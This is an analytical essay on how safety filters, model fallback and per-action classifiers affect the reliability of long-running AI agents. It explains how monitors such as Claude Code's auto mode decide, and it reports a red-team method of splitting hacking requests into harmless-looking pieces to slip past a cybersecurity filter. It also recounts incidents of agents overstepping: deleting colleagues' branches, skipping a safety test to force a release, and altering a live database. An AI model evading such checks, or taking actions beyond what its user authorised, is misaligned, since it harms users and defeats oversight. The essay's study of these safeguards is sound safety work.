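ProgramBench is the clearest example of a low fallback rate per turn becoming a high rate per run. Agents receive a compiled program without its source code and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. In tests that included teams of agents, Anthropic found that the fallback model, Opus 5, completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but under 1% of all turns. If the filter flagged 1% of turns at random, a run would need about 127 turns to have a 72% chance of at least one flag. Because Opus completed so few turns, Fable 5.1 probably resumed work after most flags instead of leaving the rest of the run to Opus. The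 task also resembles what the filter is meant to block, since Anthropic doesn't let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

The ExploitBench task was to turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, so the filter correctly flagged 407 of the 410 runs. But the flags came after an average of 27 turns, even though the task called for exploits from the start. A false flag that late in the login job could leave Opus with a half-replaced module that it hadn't designed.

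### Fable and Mythos on the same tasks

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because the weights are identical, running both on the same tasks comes close to a controlled experiment on filters. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of safety fine-tuning, which both versions share.

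The table gives success rates from Anthropic's system cards for versions 5 and 5.1. The last column gives the rates for an Opus model working alone, Opus 4.8 in the version 5 rows and Opus 5 in the version 5.1 row.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
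| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Toolathlon (office and business tasks) | 5 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical and scientific work) | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% |

The filters made little or no difference on the first four tests, but Fable did noticeably worse on both versions of Terminal-Bench.

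On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of every flagged attempt, and Anthropic counted the result towards Fable's score. Anthropic gives no standard errors for this test. Mythos made 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks. If Fable made as many and all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.3 points, so the 3.7-point gap could be partly due to chance.

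The gap is still larger than we would expect from the number of flags. Opus alone scored 5.3 points below Mythos, so giving Opus a typical 20.9% of the attempts from the start should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. The filters would explain the whole gap only if they lowered the success rate of flagged attempts by about 18 points.

One possible reason is that the filter was triggered by tasks on which Mythos is far better than Opus. This is plausible for security work. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Switching models midway may also hurt performance in itself, because Opus has to continue from a plan it didn't make. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could switch from Mythos to Opus at random points in ordinary tasks and compare the results with runs by Opus alone.

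The Terminal-Bench 4.0 result is less likely to be luck. Anthropic ran 66 tasks, with 10 attempts at each for Mythos 5.1 and 15 for Fable 5.1, and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points per model. The standard error of the difference is therefore 2.3 to 2.8 points. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos, which is about twice that standard error and more than half of Mythos's lead over Opus 5.

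Anthropic doesn't say how it scored the flagged attempts on this version. If it counted them as failures, the filters would have needed to block only about 8% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If an Opus model took over instead, the filters must have flagged many more attempts, or mainly flagged tasks on which Opus was much weaker.

### Task length or subject matter?

The gaps are more clearly related to subject matter than to task length. Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns, yet the filters didn't lower the average score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes tasks in computational biology and GPU performance, which are close to two of the areas that Fable's filters cover. Fable 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 on LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of single questions about figures from biology papers, because the filters flagged the images.

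Results from very long engineering tasks also suggest that flags don't occur at random. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 tasks on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 and Opus 5 scored 0.52. Fable did best on tasks that need sustained work over many hours. Only 5% of its attempts failed outright, about the same as Opus 5's 6%. If random flags had often stopped runs, many more attempts should have failed. If they had often switched the work to Opus, Fable's lead should have shrunk on the longest tasks. But there is no Mythos score for comparison, so the filters may still have reduced Fable's lead.

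Within security or biology work, filters may still reduce reliability more on longer tasks. A security task with 200 steps gives the filter more chances to trigger by mistake than one with 20, and none of these tests varies task length while keeping the subject the same.

Filters can also make an agent less consistent without lowering its average, if they flag a task on some attempts but not others. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, and each model tried every task three times. Mythos 5 solved 63 tasks on all three attempts and Fable 5 solved 60, but Fable 5 solved 74 at least once and Mythos 5 solved 72. The three-task difference in consistency could easily be chance, but it illustrates why pass^k, the share of tasks solved on all k attempts, is worth reporting alongside the average.

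The switch can also affect safety. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1's behaviour with filters and fallback turned on. Falling back made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the replacement models were less well aligned than Fable. The purpose of the fallback is to use models that are less capable of helping with serious harm, and the replacements were. But a user whose harmless job triggers the filter gets a weaker agent that is slightly more likely to misbehave.

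### Outside tests with and without fallback

Independent testers couldn't use Mythos 5, so they couldn't test the model without filters. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two methods gave almost the same score on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%). On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

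That drop came from the filters reacting to the questions' scientific content. Length can't explain it, since each GPQA item is a single question. With fallback to Opus, the drop nearly disappeared, because Opus could answer most of the questions well. Fallback is harder to use successfully in a workflow, since the weaker model has to continue from everything that came before the flag.

Agents' Last Exam provides some evidence on switches in the middle of a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which its filters diverted work to Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may have been harder, and there are no scores for them without the filters. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had involved a switch, the combined pass rate should have been about 21.0%, but the testers reported 22.0%, which would imply that about 15% of tasks involved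 one. They may have weighted tasks differently or counted some refusals that didn't lead to a switch.

The testers also had trouble telling which model had done the work. Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its log, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs. A company that runs agents overnight would have to do the same to learn that Opus had finished a job assigned to Fable.

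### Starting broad and narrowing later

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that broad filters let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner, and estimates that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Dangerous and legitimate biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Skilled attackers can therefore present their work as ordinary research. Because misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology at first, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

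Tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter show why blocking only obviously dangerous requests isn't enough. Testers from Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, broke hacking tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. The filter stopped requests that stated the real goal but allowed the pieces. In four of the ten sessions with this approach, the testers got a working exploit, though only with help from a weaker model. A filter broad enough to block such pieces would also block many ordinary steps in a long coding job.

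For most users, even an overcautious Fable was better than waiting. Fable scored higher than Opus alone on all six tests in the table of paired results. Those scores matter little to someone who works mainly in a blocked area, because they would get Opus most of the time anyway, with an added interruption.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so a drug researcher's agent would have gained much less.

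Fable 5.1, released in September, had 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity filter, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic achieved part of this reduction by changing its rules to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes the improvement as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. It also suggests why Anthropic wanted the change. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

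Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. These percentages can't be multiplied together because they measure different things.

If filters flagged steps at random, a 60% cut would let an agent work 2.5 times as long before facing the same chance of a flag, and an 85% cut would let it work 6.7 times as long. But the gap between Fable and Mythos hasn't clearly narrowed. When Anthropic ran the models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 scored about 93% as high as Mythos 5, and Fable 5.1 scored about 92% as high as Mythos 5.1. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest improvement, and Anthropic may still intend to block some of the flagged tasks.

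Coding agents may also have benefited less than these reductions suggest. Anthropic said that false positive rates in September were lowest for the filters on biology, frontier model development and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). It did not list the cybersecurity filter, which coding work is most likely to trigger. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, a weaker model, so an agent fixing a login page was still more likely to be interrupted on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5.

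## Checking each action and recovering from a wrong block

An action check evaluates only the agent's next action, so just reading an alarming web page doesn't trigger it. After a block, the same model usually continues the job instead of being replaced by a weaker one. A wrong block might therefore set the agent back only one step. The setback is greater if the check is often wrong or the agent has no other way forward.

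### How auto mode decides

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says people stop paying close attention after a while. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead of the user.

The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It skips file reads, because they change nothing, and edits inside the project, because the user can reverse them through version control. It checks shell commands, network requests, edits outside the project, and attempts to launch helper agents.

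It works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model answers yes or no with a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the fast stage flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides.

Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't use it to influence the classifier toward a bad decision. It removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

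| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The reasoned stage removes about 810 of the fast stage's 850 wrong blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

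The 0.4% is better supported, but it may not hold for other users. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository the agent is working in, and users have to list any company servers or storage they also trust. Users who haven't listed theirs will probably see more wrong blocks. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and other calls that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate per checked action is higher than 0.4%.

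### One wrong block in 250

If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block in n checked actions is 1 − 0.996^n. That is 33% for 100 actions and 87% for 500. The six-step login job has only three checked actions, so its chance is about 1%.

If every wrong block ended the run, only 13% of jobs with 500 checked actions would avoid being stopped by one. Auto mode instead tells the agent that the action was denied and why. According to Anthropic, a wrong block then leads to one retry, and the agent usually finds another path, but the company gives no figure for how often this happens.

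*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent reviews the request. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

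A wrong block is a kind of failed step, and the agent repairs a share r of failed steps, so the loss per checked action is 0.4% × (1 − r). The table shows the share of jobs that lose nothing to a wrong block. Its middle case sets r at 57% (four recoveries in seven).

| Share of wrong blocks the agent recovers from | 100 checked actions | 500 checked actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| 57% | 84% | 42% |
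| 90% | 96% | 82% |

Returning the denial helps a lot, but at 57% the loss over 500 checked actions is still large. An agent that stops to ask hasn't necessarily failed, since a user at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but a job running overnight would wait until morning.

OpenAI's recovery figures also don't separate wrong denials from correct ones, and wrong ones may be harder to recover from. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that a denied agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround and may continue only with a "materially safer" alternative. If the blocked action was already safe, there may be no safer alternative, and an agent that follows these rules would then have to stop.

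### When wrong blocks share a cause

Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, the process ends. Anthropic intends these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

If wrong blocks were independent, the rule would almost never stop a harmless job. The chance that three particular actions in a row are wrongly blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Reaching 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average.

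But a retry usually has the same purpose as the action it replaces, so the check can make the same mistake again. Suppose the login job ends with copying the new module to the company's test server, which nobody has listed as trusted. The check blocks the copy as a possible data leak. The agent tries a different copying command and then a web upload, and the check blocks both for the same reason. The run stops, although nothing the agent tried was dangerous.

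If a check wrongly blocked 0.4% of new actions and 80% of retries, 64% of first blocks would lead to three blocks in a row, and about 23% of jobs with 100 new actions would end this way. This loss is self-reinforcing, but it differs from self-conditioning because the fault is in the check, so the agent could reason perfectly after each block and still fail.

Hiding tool results from the classifier could create the same problem. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel all failed jobs on a computing cluster. The agent looks up their ID numbers, but the classifier doesn't see the results, so it can't tell whether the agent found an ID or made it up. It might block every cancellation. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it because hiding the results protects the classifier from instructions planted in them.

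The limit of 20 affects long sessions most, because a denial counts even if the agent easily recovered from it. OpenAI instead uses a rolling limit, which interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Occasional wrong blocks over a long run therefore don't add up to an interruption. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse.

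### How agents respond to a refusal

Neither company has published tests of what agents do after a wrong block. The closest evidence comes from a search tool that Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran built for *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026). Ordinary search tools return something even when they have nothing relevant, but this one could refuse and briefly explain that it had found no reliable results. They used 557 questions and removed the passages that contained the answers, so the correct response was to say that no answer could be found. The table averages the results for two sets of questions.

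| Agent | Gave up, ordinary tool | Gave up, refusing tool | Searches per question, refusing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 4.9 |

Qwen3-32B almost never searched a second time. That was fine here, but if the refusal had been a mistake, the agent would have missed an answer it could have found. Chandradevan and colleagues saw some of these missed answers when they used a realistic detector that sometimes refused answerable questions. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 28.3%, while most other agents lost little or nothing.

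Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. Memory helps less when an agent needs the contents of a private file. Search-R1, a model trained to search, did worse. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning included a finding the tool had never returned. In a workflow, later steps would build on that made-up finding, so an agent that ignores a block can do more damage than one that stops.

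The wording of the refusal also affected whether agents kept searching. Haiku gave up on 50% of the questions after a bare error code, 57% after an explanation, and 81% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". On one set of questions, that extra suggestion cut Qwen3-8B's searches from 4.1 to 1.7. A message meant to help an agent recover from a block could therefore make it give up sooner.

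These agents had little to gain from persisting, because the tool refused every search on the affected questions. The refusals were also worded as reports of missing information rather than as prohibitions. An agent might respond differently to a blocked push.

### An action check that nearly halved an agent's success

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agents with and without an action check on long tasks. Its benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 engineering jobs, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, the benchmark describes the first unmet requirement and lets the agent continue. The run fails if the same requirement is the first unmet one for five submissions in a row.

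AgentDoG, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, checked every proposed tool call and blocked those it classified as unsafe. The program notified the agent of the block and left it to find another way, much as auto mode does. Zhuang and colleagues also tested two ways of recovering from failure. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
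| Continue after each failed submission | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with an action check | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to an earlier state | 87.8% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost 45% of its successes with the check, even though a block didn't end the run. The check also made the agent less consistent. Only 40 of the 82 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, the lowest figure for any combination of model and method.

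A loss at each step could explain GPT-5.4's result. Its runs without the check averaged about 50 events, counting both model replies and tool calls, which suggests about 25 tool calls. Permanently losing 2.4% of the remaining runs at each call would be enough to cut success by 45%. But GPT-5.4 mini's runs were longer, averaging 72 events, and its success rate didn't fall. Perhaps the smaller model makes more destructive mistakes, so the blocks saved about as many of its runs as they spoiled. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many blocks were wrong, so this is a guess.

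The tasks may also have caused blocks that no retry could avoid. In one job, the agent has to record leaked passwords so that a colleague can replace them, and then erase them from the repository's history. AgentDoG's instructions tell it to block actions that expose credentials or destroy repository metadata. If it followed them literally, it would block this job whichever commands the agent chose.

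AgentDoG is also far less accurate than auto mode appears to be. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AgentDoG on recorded agent runs, and it flagged 58.7% of the safe ones. The MettleBench result therefore shows that letting the agent continue can't make up for a check that is often wrong, but it doesn't show that every action check ruins long tasks.

### Returning to an earlier state

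The most successful method in the table lets an agent undo part of a run. Before each model reply, the program saves a checkpoint of the prompt and the workspace files. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The program restores the prompt and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In one job, GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library and then ran a cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six files that it was supposed to preserve. An agent that continued from that point never recreated the originals. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs. The agent with checkpoints returned to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, used the right setting and completed the job.

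To test recovery on its own, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and let two copies of the agent continue from each. The copy that could go back rescued 15 runs, and the copy that could only go forward rescued four. The advantage of going back was modest on tasks with the shortest runs and much larger on the rest. We'd expect this if longer runs give errors more chances to do lasting damage.

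The program has to restore both the files and the prompt. When it restored the prompt but left the altered files in place, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% it achieved when nothing was restored. Pakhomov and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale when they removed an error from an agent's history but left it in the grid. Leaving out the note lowered the success rate to 51.2%, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

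This kind of recovery can restore files in the workspace, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. It also relied on a program that showed the agent what was still wrong after each submission. Many real workflows have no such program, and an agent that doesn't know it has failed has no reason to go back. Zhuang and colleagues didn't combine checkpoints with the action check, so it is unclear how many of the successes GPT-5.4 lost could have been recovered by returning to a checkpoint.

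### When a check makes an agent more reliable

Since a reliable agent must also avoid unauthorised damage, a check can improve reliability by stopping it. Anthropic built auto mode partly in response to its own incidents, in which Claude was trying to help. In one, an engineer's login token ended up on an internal computing cluster. In another, the agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Other cases included:

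- A user asked for old branches to be cleaned up, and the agent deleted branches from the shared repository.
- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's.
- A safety test stopped a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the test.

Auto mode stops about 83% of damaging actions. If agents recover from 57% of wrong blocks, each checked action adds about a 0.17% chance that a harmless job fails. The check then prevents more failures than it causes if the agent attempts a damaging action more than about once in 480 checked actions. If agents recover from 90% of wrong blocks, the break-even point is about once in 2,100.

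This treats an unfinished job and a deleted branch as equally bad. Most teams would mind the deleted branch more, so the check is worthwhile even at lower rates of damage. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude attempts such actions, so we can't tell whether it does so often enough to justify the check.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard, Vanguard, gave better protection than other guards and also let agents finish more legitimate work. Vanguard predicts where a run is heading before it judges the next step. For example, updating a graphics driver looks harmless by itself but might break a program the agent set up earlier.

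With Vanguard, the attack success rate was 15.9 percentage points lower than the average for six other defences, and the completion rate for benign tasks was 5.1 points higher. The study also includes an agent with no guard.

| Defence | Benign tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 39.7% |
| Vanguard | 68.0% | 7.1% |
| Average of the other six | 62.9% | 23.0% |
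| Llama Guard 3 | 58.8% | 17.9% |

Vanguard therefore avoided the drop in completed benign tasks that most of the other defences caused, but it didn't help the agent complete more of them than it would have alone. Four of those six defences, including Llama Guard, ended the run at the first flag, so a wrong flag always made the task fail.

Matching the unguarded agent is still a good result, but the test of benign work was small and easy, just one run of AgentDojo's 97 short tasks. The three other benchmarks, two of which use long tasks, measured only attacks. Xiong and colleagues also chose a training setting that did well on these same tests. A different setting cut successful attacks further but lowered benign completion to 46.4%.

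Of the action checks covered here, only AgentDoG with GPT-5.4 mini raised completion above an unguarded agent's. The gain was 2.5 points over three runs, which could be chance.

### Choosing when to intervene

A check can also detect a real danger but interrupt at the wrong moment. Gu and colleagues trained a monitor, StepSafe, to choose at each step between continuing, asking the user and stopping. In each unsafe training run, they marked the step where the risk first became visible, the step that broke the rules, and the last step where stopping would still prevent the harm.

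The monitor's reward depended on these marks. Before any risk was visible, the monitor earned a point only for letting the agent continue. Between the first sign of risk and the violation, it earned a full point for asking and half a point for stopping the agent. At the last step where the violation could still be prevented, it earned points only for stopping the agent. In the deleted-branches case, the monitor should let the agent list the branches, ask when the agent prepares a pattern that also matches colleagues' branches, and stop the agent if it issues the command to delete them.

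Gu and colleagues tested monitors on 4,033 recorded runs.

| Monitor | Safe runs never interrupted | Unsafe runs not stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 18.0% |
| StepSafe-4B | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.9% | 47.0% |
| AgentDoG | 41.3% | 8.2% |

Even the least intrusive monitor interrupted more than one safe run in ten. The rate on ordinary work should be lower, because these benchmarks are designed to test safety judgments. The runs were recordings, so the test could not measure whether an agent would have recovered from an interruption.

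The training results suggest that a monitor benefits from feedback on its false alarms as well as on violations. When Gu and colleagues gave the monitor detailed feedback only on violations, the share of safe runs it left alone fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. When they added rules drawn from its false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%, and the monitor interrupted unsafe runs too early less often. An early interruption can stop harmless steps unrelated to the danger.

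### The case for limits outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers should limit agents' permissions from outside instead of trying to train safe behaviour into them. They say a model can learn to recognise harmful text because such text is harmful whoever asked for it. The command delete_user(7731), however, is harmless as text, and whether running it does harm depends on whether the user authorised it.

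They write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses and A for the authority the user granted. The action goes too far when auth(a) is not contained in A. They argue that training can teach the model only surface cues, because A isn't part of the text it reads.

Li and Zhao propose an alternative based on least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A separate mechanism compares each action with what the user has permitted, then allows it, narrows it or passes it to a person. Because this mechanism would provide the protection, they think developers could remove defences trained into the model, which would also remove the losses Li and Zhao reported in *The Autonomy Tax*.

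They cite two findings in support. First, a model trained to resist malicious instructions carried out account deletions disguised as product tests in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. Second, leading models without such training often took more authority than they needed. In one of the group's studies, agents used only the minimum authority for fewer than 15% of requests, partly because powerful tools often require fewer details. For example, a tool that works on a whole account doesn't require the agent to specify a folder. Tests that record only whether a model refused would miss this excess authority, because the task succeeds with or without it.

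But the claim that authority is missing from the text is too strong. In the login job, the prompt includes the user's request to push the repair. Auto mode's classifier also judges authority from text, and it catches most overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the classifier blocked actions the user had requested, so those messages must contain much of the relevant information.

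The text is often vague, which causes trouble outside the model as well as inside it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. A separate mechanism can't compare an action with A if nobody has specified A. Li and Zhao list specifying authority and the rate of false blocks among the unsolved problems.

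False blocks are a serious problem for purely mechanical limits. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox stopped 720 of 10,000 actions, and the reviewer approved 99% of those 720. Without a reviewer or a user to approve the stopped actions, the sandbox would have blocked about 7% of all actions, nearly all apparently harmless. At that rate, an agent would have a 53% chance of at least one block in ten actions. The reviewer solves most of this problem, but it is a language model that reads text, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands.

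Frequent blocks can also lead people to remove the limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had given Codex permission to run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything. Others switched to a mode with no sandbox.

Removing the model's own defences would also leave some harmful actions unchecked. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, and OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Without triggering either check, an agent with poor judgment could ruin files it is allowed to change. Li and Zhao report no test of an agent that relies on outside limits instead of trained defences over a long task.

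One advantage of outside limits for long workflows is that they leave the model unchanged, so steps that don't trigger them are unaffected. A fixed sandbox rule also applies the same way at step 500 as at step 5. Users can reduce the number of actions that need checking, too. OpenAI recommends giving the agent access to the folders it needs and pre-approving specific commands, such as the one that runs the project's tests. At auto mode's error rate, cutting the number of checked actions in a job from 100 to 20 would lower the chance of at least one wrong block from 33% to 8%.
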